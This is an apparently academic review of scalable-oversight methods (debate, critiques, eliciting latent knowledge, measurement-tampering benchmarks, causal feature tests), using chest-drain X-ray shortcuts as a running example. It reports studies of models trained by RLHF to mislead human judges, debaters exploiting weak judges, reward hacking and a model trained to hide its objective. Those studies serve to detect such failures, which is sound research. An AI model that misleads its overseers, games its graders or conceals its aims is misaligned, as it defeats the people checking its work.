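Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks. When the researchers assigned the answers, debate was more accurate than consultancy on all nine tasks. But it clearly improved on the judge's unaided answers only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in a task with images, the results were mixed. An overseer looking at X-rays is in much the same position as that judge, since they can see every image but cannot interpret all of them.

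### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion about the answer, whereas a layperson may already think that a model can reasonably rely on chest tubes. Experiments on people with mistaken beliefs are therefore more relevant to that layperson's case.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. A debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific and technological subjects that few people know about. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the 507 participants started with a false general belief about their subject.

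The table below shows human judges' accuracy in the four experiments. Where the first column has two figures, the first is for judges who then had one adviser and the second is for judges who then read a debate.

| Experiment | Without help | With one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
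| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61%, 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51%, 41% | 49% | 58% |

The last row is the closest to a feature audit, because the subjects were specialised and the debaters had no verified quotes to show. It also shows the weakest result. Its percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges. The improvement is real, but the final figure is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs without making these judges reliable.

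Combining judges' verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues pooled independent verdicts and weighted each by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

Weaker AI judges were less predictable than people. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. An overseer who wants an AI model to judge debates would have to test that model first.

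The way a debater argues can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, while the facts of the story stayed the same. The tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect might be smaller in an average debate.

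Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a trick. This group chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so recognising the trick may have protected them. Jargon is a particular worry in medicine, where a layperson cannot easily tell a necessary technical term from an unnecessary one.

Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% against 41%). But there were only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the difference may have arisen because some stories were easier than others. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, against 46% for those who gave other explanations. This doesn't show that telling people to look for physical evidence would help, since the solutions to these stories may have depended on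 it.

Reading arguments for both answers may help people most when an AI adviser is wrong. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and let them talk to a language model that was right 75% of the time. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This group's final accuracy was 73% and the other group's was 69%, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. On questions the model got wrong, those who read both arguments were clearly more accurate.

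Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method that, when tested with human judges and a leading AI model, had outperformed an adviser that chooses its own answer. This comparison is demanding but fair for an overseer who already has an AI labeler that is usually right.

### Critiques and suggested checks

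A critique points out what may be wrong with a single answer. For a feature labeled "edge of collapsed lung", the overseer might read that three of the top-activating examples show a skin fold instead. Bowman and colleagues describe a family of methods in which one AI model raises such points while a person supervises another model.

A critic can mislead a judge by missing the real fault, which makes a bad label look as though it has survived scrutiny, or by raising a false objection to a good label. Khan and colleagues note that judging whether a critique is correct can be difficult, and that a critique of the critique may help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a critic helps a weaker judge check answers in subjects where they can be verified, but a legitimacy judgement often has no verifiable answer to check against.

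Recchia and colleagues tested a related form of help, in which an AI model suggests what to check. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, using GPT-4's answer and about 20 minutes of web research per question. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them evaluate its answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

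The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants' confidence grew whenever they found support for any part of an answer, even if the conclusion was false. A layperson checking the label "edge of collapsed lung" could likewise confirm that a collapsed lung has a visible edge and feel reassured, without learning whether the feature detects that edge.

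Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study, and two did worse than almost all of those participants. The group is too small for a firm conclusion, but an overseer could guard against this bias with little effort by having labelers record their own view before they see the AI model's label.

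### Training that makes wrong answers persuasive

In most of these experiments, researchers told the adviser or debater to defend a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that ordinary training can make wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it. They trained small language models on automatic scores that stood in for human approval, then had people judge work the models produced before and after this training. The judges had three minutes for an answer about a long passage, which they could consult, or ten minutes for a computer program.

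The training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their mistakes harder to catch. On the reading questions, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. On the programs, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

The trained models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run. A method for detecting misleading answers from a model's internal activity did no better than chance on these models, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

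The judges in this study lacked time rather than expertise, and both models were small. A developer who trained an AI labeler on laypeople's approval of its labels could still get a similar result. For example, if laypeople preferred labels with more anatomical detail, the labeler would learn to add it whether or not the feature's activity supported it.

Researchers have since used debate for training, and Carro and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that training debaters with a weaker AI judge made answers in mathematics more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues provided the first evidence that models trained with debate are less likely to exploit flaws in their reward than models given standard training on AI feedback. Debate may therefore reduce the problem that Wen and colleagues found,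 but has not removed it.

### How a debate over the drain feature might run

Suppose two copies of a strong AI model debate the drain feature in front of a layperson. One argues that the feature marks pneumothorax, and the other that it marks its treatment. Both may show X-rays from a hospital's archive. Software confirms that each image is real and displays how active the feature was on it, so the images serve roughly the same purpose as the verified quotes in the story experiments.

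The first debater might open with the ten X-rays that activate the feature most, all from patients with a pneumothorax. The second would point out the tube in each one. It would then show that the feature is active on some X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax, and inactive on some with a pneumothorax but no tube.

A layperson could follow this exchange, since people without medical training can learn to recognise tubes and anyone can read the activity figures. But they would have to trust the recorded diagnoses, and the radiologists in Rafferty and Rajan's study rejected most of the pneumothorax labels they reviewed.

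Each debater also chooses which images to show, and a large archive probably contains a few that suit either side. The layperson would do better to ask for counts, such as how many of all the X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax activate the feature. A collection like Fel and colleagues' training set, where drains and pneumothorax always occur together, would have no such X-rays to count.

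If the first debater loses this argument, it can concede that the feature detects tubes and claim that tubes are good evidence of disease. The second would reply that doctors usually insert the tube after they have found the pneumothorax. The layperson can't confirm this from the X-rays in the debate, but can look it up or ask a radiologist one question. Carro and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that this fact would change some people's minds, though the verdict would still depend on what the model is for.

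The debate becomes much harder to judge if the first debater produces an X-ray on which the feature is active and no tube is visible. The first debater says a faint line near the ribs is the edge of the lung, and the second says it is a skin fold. The software can confirm that the image is real but can't identify the line. A layperson can understand a quoted sentence by reading it, but here they would have to trust one debater's description of the image.

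| Claim in dispute | What would settle it | Could a layperson settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The highlighted object is a tube | The image | Usually |
| The feature follows the tube and not the disease | Counts of X-rays with only one of the two | Yes, if the recorded diagnoses are right |
| Doctors usually insert the drain after the diagnosis | A textbook or a radiologist | Only by trusting one of them |
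| The faint line is a lung edge and not a skin fold | A radiologist's reading, or perhaps another scan | No |
| The model may use signs of treatment | The purpose of the model | Only if they know the purpose |

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a way to decide which of these claims a layperson should check. It separates two ways a check can fail. The check may pass a false claim even when the person does it properly, or the person may do it incorrectly. If the first happens at most 5% of the time and the second at most 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 15% of the time and two independent checks at most about 2% of the time. Both rates could be that low for tubes. For skin folds, a layperson might do little better than guessing, and a second look would not help much because they would probably repeat the same mistake.

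Both debaters may also be wrong. For example, the feature might respond to ECG electrodes, which neither side has any reason to mention. A debate between two fixed answers could narrow a judge's thinking, as GPT-4's lists of diagnoses may have done to the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study. An overseer could reduce this risk by allowing the judge to answer "neither".

The closest existing work on features tests their descriptions. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a description as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves, and covers methods that use counterexamples to revise it. These methods critique claims about what a feature responds to, but they do not measure whether an argument helps a non-expert decide if the model should rely on that feature.

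A sandwiching experiment could measure this directly. Researchers could train a classifier with a planted cue, then have laypeople judge its features without help, with an AI label, with a critique, or after a debate. They could then score the laypeople's verdicts against those of radiologists. The features should include some that respond to lung edges and skin folds, because a test with only tubes and text tags would probably make debate look more useful than it would be in a real audit.

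## Features that no available judge can tell apart

Radiologists can determine which verdicts about lung edges are right. For some future models there may be no such expert, because the model will encode more information about its subject than any person knows.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known account of this situation. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out the plan whose forecast looks best to people. Some plans would tamper with the camera. The model has to take the tampering into account to forecast the picture correctly, so its internal state contains information about it. The aim is to train a "reporter" that uses this information to answer questions about the diamond, but people can only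 supply training answers for cases they understand. A reporter that translates what the model has worked out would fit those answers perfectly, but so would one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters differ only when the video would fool a person. If people make mistakes in the training answers, training favours the second reporter because it reproduces those mistakes.

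### Two classifiers with the same answers

Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, turned this into a narrower problem for interpretability. Let D be all the inputs that a task covers, and let A be a part of D that includes every input for which the overseer has a label. The overseer receives two classifiers, with

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in A

One classifier does the intended task and the other does something different, so the intended one is more accurate on D as a whole. The overseer cannot tell which is which from the classifiers' answers on A, and has to examine how each one reaches its answers.

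In the hard version of the problem, the overseer has no task inputs from outside A. In the relaxed version, the overseer also has inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but no labels for them. Both versions allow other unlabelled data, such as a language model's pretraining text. Marks would rather see progress on the hard version because he is unsure that an overseer could rely on having many inputs on which the classifiers disagree.

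In Fel and colleagues' X-ray training set, drains and pneumothorax always occurred together, so a drain detector and a lung-edge detector could agree on every image. An overseer with only those images would face the hard version of the problem. One who also had unlabelled X-rays of other patients would face the relaxed version, and a radiologist could solve it by labelling a few of those X-rays. Marks is concerned with cases where nobody can supply such labels.

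Marks presents SHIFT, the method that removed gender from the classifier of professors and nurses, as a solution to a simple case of the hard version. A reader objected that the team had interpreted the features using general text, which presumably mentions female professors and male nurses. Marks replied that the training biographies would probably have been enough. The biographies could not have ruled out the hypothesis that a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he thinks that hypothesis would be crazy. His judgment is reasonable for pronouns, but in an unfamiliar subject a labeler may not know which hypotheses are crazy.

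### "True" and "true according to smart humans"

Marks's procedure for telling the classifiers apart has four steps:

1. Train autoencoders on the model underneath the classifiers.
2. Find the features most responsible for the answers on A.
3. Interpret those features and flag any that look wrong for the task.
4. Choose the classifier with the fewest flagged features.

He then applies it to a model that has more knowledge than any person and classifies statements as true or false. The good classifier outputs the model's best guess about whether a statement is true, while the bad one outputs the model's best guess about what a smart human would think. Both label "Paris is the capital of France" as true, but they may give different answers about whether any input could make a complicated program return something harmful.

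Marks expects the third step to fail completely. The bad classifier might rely on a feature for "true according to smart humans" and the good one on a feature for "true". Among statements that people can judge, the same examples would activate both features. Among other statements the examples would differ, but a labeler would have to know which statements were true to tell the features apart, so judging the features would be as hard for the overseer as judging the behaviour.

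The argument would hold even if the earlier steps worked less well than it assumes. Marks worries that autoencoders miss part of what a model computes, and he sets this aside only to isolate the problem of interpretation. An autoencoder might also merge the two ideas into one feature, because they nearly always occur together.

The network may even contain no feature for the truth. Testing for primes provides a comparable case. If n is prime, then dividing aⁿ by n leaves the same remainder as dividing a by n, for every whole number a. Some composite numbers, such as 561, also pass this test for every a. A network that had learned only this test would do the same kind of calculation for 561 as for a prime, and nothing inside it would distinguish them. Other efficient tests do, but the network might not have learned one.

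The third step assumes that a labeler can understand a feature only through the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes. Most researchers now work this way, which Marks finds unsatisfactory because the aim was to stop judging models by their inputs and outputs. Even so, SHIFT shows that features can be easier to judge than a classifier's answers. On the training biographies, the classifier's answers gave no sign that it relied on gender.

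That worked because the model represented gender with simple, recognisable features. A model might also represent what smart humans believe with several features, such as ones for textbooks, experts and common mistakes. Marks's argument applies fully only if the model represents this with a single feature.

Some newer methods do not use activating examples. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, and cites other work that trains separate decoders to interpret activations. These methods remove the assumption about inputs but may not resolve the ambiguity. If training relies on answers that people can check, the persona or decoder could learn to report what people would believe.

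### Three replies

Marks's preferred reply is to interpret a feature by its role among other features. A feature for whether a program is safe should depend on features that describe the program, while a feature for whether people would think it safe should also depend on features about people. A labeler could notice this difference without knowing whether the program is safe.

Tracing such roles is difficult. Marks describes his team's own catalogue of thousands of feature circuits as "pretty slapdash". The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that are still challenging to interpret fully. But an overseer may not need a full interpretation, since it could be enough to establish that the answer depends on features about people.

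Another reader of Marks's article suggested checking whether a classifier uses a feature for how smart the questioner is to decide what answer to give, and not merely how to phrase it. Such a feature would be a warning sign, and looking for it takes no knowledge of the subject. But a classifier could imitate one fixed standard of human opinion, whoever was asking, and would then not need the feature. Finding it would therefore be much better evidence than failing to find it.

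An overseer may also need to convince other people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals must rest at least partly on the model's behaviour. A suspicious feature would be more persuasive evidence if its activity also predicted when the model misbehaves.

The remaining reply is to choose problems where the bad model must represent something plainly suspicious. In Marks's vault example, a classifier that only checks whether the diamond appears on camera must always depend on features about the camera, and he thinks any useful interpretability tool should be able to detect this.

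But a good classifier might use the camera too, because a working camera is excellent evidence that the diamond is there. Flagging every camera feature could remove that evidence. A better sign of trouble would be an answer that follows the camera even when other information points to tampering. The labeler must also know which things are only measurements, which is obvious for a camera but not for a chest drain.

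### Tests with tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents versions of the vault problem that researchers can score. In one, short Python programs describe a vault containing a diamond, and a "robber" and a "protector" each run some code. Three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock and the protector's code has rigged the shine and description measurements, so all three come out positive even though the diamond is gone.

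The training data have a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where some have been tampered with but aren't labeled as such. This makes the task a relaxed version of Marks's problem. The vault data had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted ones, every measurement was positive but the diamond was missing. The team scored each method by its AUROC for telling real successes from fake ones, and also trained a classifier on the true answers to find out how well a method could do.

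| Dataset | What the overseer wants to know | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness, printed description | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | Did the AI in the story really make its profit target? | GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find | Three techniques beat the baselines but stayed far from the best possible score |
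| Edited texts | Did the original text meet a certain condition? | Whether the edited text has three traits | Some techniques beat the baselines but stayed well short of the best possible score |
| Programs | Is the program correct? | Test cases | No technique closed much of the gap |

One of the better techniques looks for signs of failed tampering. When the measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The technique trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to recognise such cases, then applies it to cases where all the measurements are positive. This doesn't require anyone to interpret a feature, but it does require some attempts at tampering to fail visibly. If tampering always succeeded, the probe would have little to learn from.

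These results suggest that a network's activations can contain usable information about tampering that the measurements do not show. Nobody read features in this work, so the results are not evidence that a person could find the information that way. Marks proposes the benchmark as a test of whether interpretability can do better.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a model retains knowledge of the right answer when it gives a wrong one. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". When checking addition for Bob, for instance, the model had to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained 96 models in total, one for each combination of eight base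 models and 12 sets of questions.

The team trained probes on Alice's easiest questions, where people could check the answers, and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe could have learned to predict either the correct answer or whatever the model was about to output, since the two were the same for Alice. The researchers measured the outcome by

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

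The floor is 0.53, the AUROC of a probe that learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is 0.87, the AUROC of a probe for the correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. When the test questions were not harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%.

A separate method learned what the activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without training on any examples of Bob.

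This is encouraging because it means that a direction for the correct answer can exist even when the model outputs something else, and that easy examples can be enough to find it. But the team had taught the models the correct answers in Alice's contexts. Bob's errors also followed crude rules, whereas an accurate imitation of smart humans would be right most of the time, which would make it much harder to separate from the truth. Probes on later layers also sometimes followed the model's output rather than the correct answer.

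Two methods that search for truth largely without labels did worse when the team trained them on more unlabelled data. Each recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but they recovered only 15% and 36% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. An overseer with the extra inputs of the relaxed version could therefore get worse results by using them.

A secret can be much easier to deal with when anyone can recognise it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a word without saying it. Both ordinary questioning and interpretability methods recovered the word. A person can check a candidate word against the hints, but has no similar way to check whether a feature means "true" or "believed true".

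### When another feature is more conspicuous than truth

A 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic and its partners tested methods for getting true answers from a model without reliable labels. Some are unsupervised, such as searching for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation receive opposite scores. Others involve training on an easy labelled task, such as picking the larger of two numbers, in the hope that the result carries over to harder tasks.

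Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. They then added a cue that favoured one of the two at random:

| Cue | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt says that a professor gave this answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
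| Extra punctuation in the solution | Changed by less than 5 points |
| The solution is in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most conspicuous of the three to the model. It is also the closest to Marks's worry, since it contrasts what is true with what somebody believes. Searching for consistency is unlikely to separate truth from belief, because a sensible person's beliefs are mostly consistent too.

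Naming the wanted property in the prompt did not solve the problem. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. One family of combined probes avoided this but still confused toxic comments with sexually explicit ones. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, adds that one method classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

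The methods also struggled when failures were rare. The team tested whether they could detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sequences that were at least 99% safe. Only the method trained on the easy labelled task exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a larger model but 0.67 with the small one.

Nobody read features in these experiments, and a labeler shown a feature for political leaning would probably recognise it. The results are more worrying for an overseer who hopes to do without a labeler. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because the methods are most useful where nobody has the right answers to check against. A method could do well on ordinary maths problems and then track something else in the task that matters.

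Some judgements cannot come from the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was asked only which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. A hospital's decision about whether its model may use a patient's race would also have to come from outside the model.

### Modelling what the overseer believes

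People's judgements can be informative even when their beliefs are wrong, if we know what they believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Taken at face value, their approval rewards putting the hand in front of the ball. But if we know they thought the hand was holding the ball, their approval is evidence that they value grasping.

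Their mathematical model can be applied to the vault. Suppose the overseer assigns a value r₁ to the diamond being there and r₂ to its appearing on camera. Their rating of a scene is

rating = b₁r₁ + b₂r₂

where b₁ and b₂ are how strongly they believe each feature is present. The scene's true value has the same form, with the features' actual strengths in place of the believed ones.

An overseer who always trusts the camera has b₁ = b₂. If they rate a scene with a visible diamond at 10, this shows only that r₁ + r₂ = 10, so they might care about the diamond or just about the picture. If they then give a 0 to a simulated scene in which they know the diamond is gone and a photograph covers the lens, r₂ = 0 and so r₁ = 10. In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the overseer has believed to be present.

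The overseer therefore doesn't have to see through every trick. Some cases that they understand, including invented ones, can be enough to establish what they want. This helps with legitimacy, but the overseer still needs a way to tell whether the diamond is there in a scene that would fool them.

The calculation also requires an exact account of the overseer's features and beliefs, which Lang and Forré accept is unrealistic. They prove that a richer set of features can be used instead, if a linear translation connects it to the overseer's features in a way that fits the overseer's beliefs. Sparse autoencoders perform a similar translation, so Lang and Forré suggest building the richer set from a large pretrained AI model, but they have not tested this. Building it would probably require separating what the AI model represents as true from what it represents the overseer as believing, the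 distinction Marks expects labelers to miss.

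## Tests that do not rely on recognising the feature

Even if nobody can say what a feature detects, an overseer can test whether a model relies on it by switching it off and comparing the model's answers. If a pneumothorax classifier's scores fall sharply, it was relying on that feature. If they barely change, it probably wasn't, although another feature carrying the same information may have compensated.

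### Changing the feature or the input

An overseer who suspects a particular cue can also edit it out of the input, which is easiest with text. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in language models and test possible causes by editing the prompts. In 26 of 30 answers, one model asked to explain a short computer program misstated the range of numbers that a function could return. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which did not match what the code did. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers. A complete investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2.

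Someone who cannot program could follow that result, though they would need a programmer to tell them that the original answer was wrong.

Images are harder to edit convincingly. *PRISM* (2025) describes an image generator that removes medical devices from chest X-rays from written instructions while leaving the signs of disease in place. An overseer could use such a tool to erase a chest drain and see whether the classifier's score falls. But if the tool also smoothed away the edge of the lung, a sound model's score would fall too, so someone has to check the edits. A layperson could see that the drain was gone, but not whether the lung edge was intact. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), blinded readers judged 93.3% of a new editor's changes valid, compared with 82.1% for an older editor.

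Neither approach helps an overseer who has no cue in mind. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, developed a method that tests tens of thousands of candidates, including the 20,000 most common English words. It applies to models that take both images and text, and handles each word as follows:

1. A separate model scores how well the word fits each image in a collection.
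2. A linear regression finds the direction v in the tested model's activations that best predicts those scores.
3. The method calculates how much a small step in that direction would change the model's answer.
4. It repeats the calculation on resampled images and keeps the word only if the effect is very unlikely to be chance.

For a model that classifies skin lesions, the third step is

sensitivity = average over images of (∇S · v)

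where S is the log-probability of the answer "malignant" and ∇S is how S changes with each activation.

A simpler method is to look for words that describe the images the model classifies as malignant, without examining the model's internals. This can wrongly suggest that a model relies on something it doesn't use. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia from the lungs alone, and the overseer tests it on X-rays from a hospital where most pneumonia patients have a particular marker in the corner of the image. The classifier's answers will correlate with the marker, even though removing the marker would not change them.

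Janizek and colleagues recreated this problem with simple drawings of shapes. They trained 60 models on data in which a spurious feature usually went with one label, then examined them using images in which it went with the other. Visual Concept Ranking found the true direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations. The researchers had reversed the correlation on purpose, so 18% is close to a worst case. Both methods worked well when the test images resembled the training data, but an overseer often doesn't have that data and so cannot check the resemblance.

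In an earlier test with eight pairs of features, the method's sensitivity scores tracked the measured effects for six pairs, such as squares and circles, but not for the two based on position (left and right, top and bottom). Heatmaps are better at locating a cue, so an overseer worried about a tag in one corner should use them as well.

On photographs of skin, two of the directions that pushed one model towards "malignant" were labelled "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin). The images that best matched these directions showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy, not tattoos or bleeding. The researchers then drew ink dots on generated pictures of skin. The dots raised the model's predicted probability of malignancy for darker skin in every condition, but for lighter skin only when the prompt contained no worked examples. In a related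 model, directions labelled "neck" and "hair" pushed towards "benign", and generated pictures of faces and scalps did get lower malignancy scores than pictures of plain skin.

A layperson who trusted the label "purpura" might have approved the ink feature, because bleeding sounds like a medical sign. The experiment with dots would let them correct the label without any medical knowledge. But to see why ink is a bad basis for a diagnosis, they would need to know that a doctor who draws on a lesion already suspects cancer. The face and scalp results are even harder to judge, because some skin cancers are more common on some parts of the body. A dermatologist might therefore accept a modest adjustment for location and reject a large one.

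Causal tests can therefore show that a model relies on a feature, and how much, but not whether it should.

### Data in which the correlation breaks

A spurious cue often predicts the label in one place but not in another, so testing a model somewhere new can show that it relies on one. The table below uses invented numbers to compare two classifiers. One detects only drains, and the other detects only the edge of the lung, which it gets right 85% of the time. Each hospital supplies 100 patients with a pneumothorax and 100 without.

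| Hospital | Pneumothorax patients with a drain | Other patients with a drain | Accuracy of drain detector | Accuracy of lung-edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which supplied the training data | 90 | 10 | 90% | 85% |
| B, which takes its X-rays at the same stage of treatment | 90 | 10 | 90% | 85% |
| C, which takes its X-rays before treatment | 10 | 10 | 50% | 85% |

The drop in accuracy at hospital C reveals the drain detector, and the overseer can see that drop without knowing what a drain is. Measuring it requires correct diagnoses from hospital C, which someone with medical knowledge must supply.

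Testing only at Hospital B would be worse, because an overseer would see the drain detector keep its full accuracy and would prefer it to the sound model. Testing at ten more hospitals like B would only make the overseer more confident in that choice.

*When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) tested a classifier meant to recognise Parkinson's disease from the way people walk. The test used people the classifier had not been trained on, which is the usual safeguard. But every test group, like the training data, contained patients from one site and healthy controls from another, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the site. The recording site alone predicted the diagnosis better than the walk did.

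Unrelated hospitals can also share cues. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites a study in which networks had learned to treat a patient's position during the scan as a sign of COVID-19. The study concluded that testing on outside data is not enough to ensure reliability. Very sick patients are often X-rayed lying down wherever they are treated, so this cue would probably also be present in another hospital's data.

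A drop in accuracy does not prove that a model relies on a spurious cue. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) found that a model's errors at new hospitals grew as the patients became less like those in its training data. A pneumothorax detector that uses the intended feature could still do worse at a hospital where cases are smaller and fainter.

An overseer can narrow this down by combining the two tests, measuring accuracy at each hospital with a given feature on and then off. A feature that raises accuracy at hospital A but lowers it at hospital C is a good candidate for a spurious cue, even if nobody knows what it detects. If the feature raises accuracy everywhere, it may be the intended one, or it may be a spurious cue present at every hospital.

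Once someone has identified the cue, one archive may be enough to tell the two detectors apart. At hospital A, 10 patients have a pneumothorax and no drain, and 10 have a drain and no pneumothorax. The drain detector gets all 20 wrong, while the lung-edge detector should get about 17 right. Kina and Petersen applied this principle by building test sets with equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and disease.

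Zhao and colleagues used drain labels in another way, by counting where a classifier's false alarms fell. In their first pneumothorax model, 40% of false alarms were on X-rays with a drain, compared with about 16% expected if drains had played no role. After clinicians explained the problem to the coding agent, the share fell to 19%. The revised model also did better on drain-free X-rays from every hospital collection they tried. This is good evidence that the model came to rely less on drains, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on cues that no one had labeled.

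### Testing the labeler

The overseer can also test the labeler by mixing planted cues, such as Adebayo and colleagues' text tags, into the batch and counting how many the labeler flags. The batch should include features known to be intended too, to expose a labeler who flags everything.

A perfect score on a small batch of planted cues is weak evidence that a labeler rarely misses them. If a labeler catches each cue independently with probability s, they catch all n with probability sⁿ. For s = 0.74 and n = 10 this is about 5%, so a labeler who catches ten out of ten could still be missing a quarter of such cues. A perfect score on thirty cues is stronger evidence, because a labeler who catches 90% of such cues would get one only about 4% of the time.

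Researchers have run tests like this on whole models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly. Reward models are the automatic graders that developers use in training. The researchers invented 52 flaws in these graders, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, and wrote documents describing the flaws for the model to learn from. They rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws, and it then exploited the other five as well. They also trained it to hide what it was doing. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this.

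| Team | Access | Route | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, autoencoders | A feature led to the documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, autoencoders | Odd behaviour, then a feature | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data | Leading prompts, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find the objective | More than 70 |

The fastest team used autoencoder features, but this seems to give feature audits only limited support, because Marks and colleagues later found one of the documents with an ordinary search of the training data, using the sentence that team 1 had typed into the model. When an auditor started instead from an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with misplaced chocolate, the features still pointed to the documents, while the search usually failed.

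The game had only four teams, so it is weak evidence about which tools are best. It was also easier for non-experts because the feature's top-activating examples were English documents that explained the model's objective outright and took no special knowledge to understand, whereas training X-rays come with no text explaining that drains are a shortcut.

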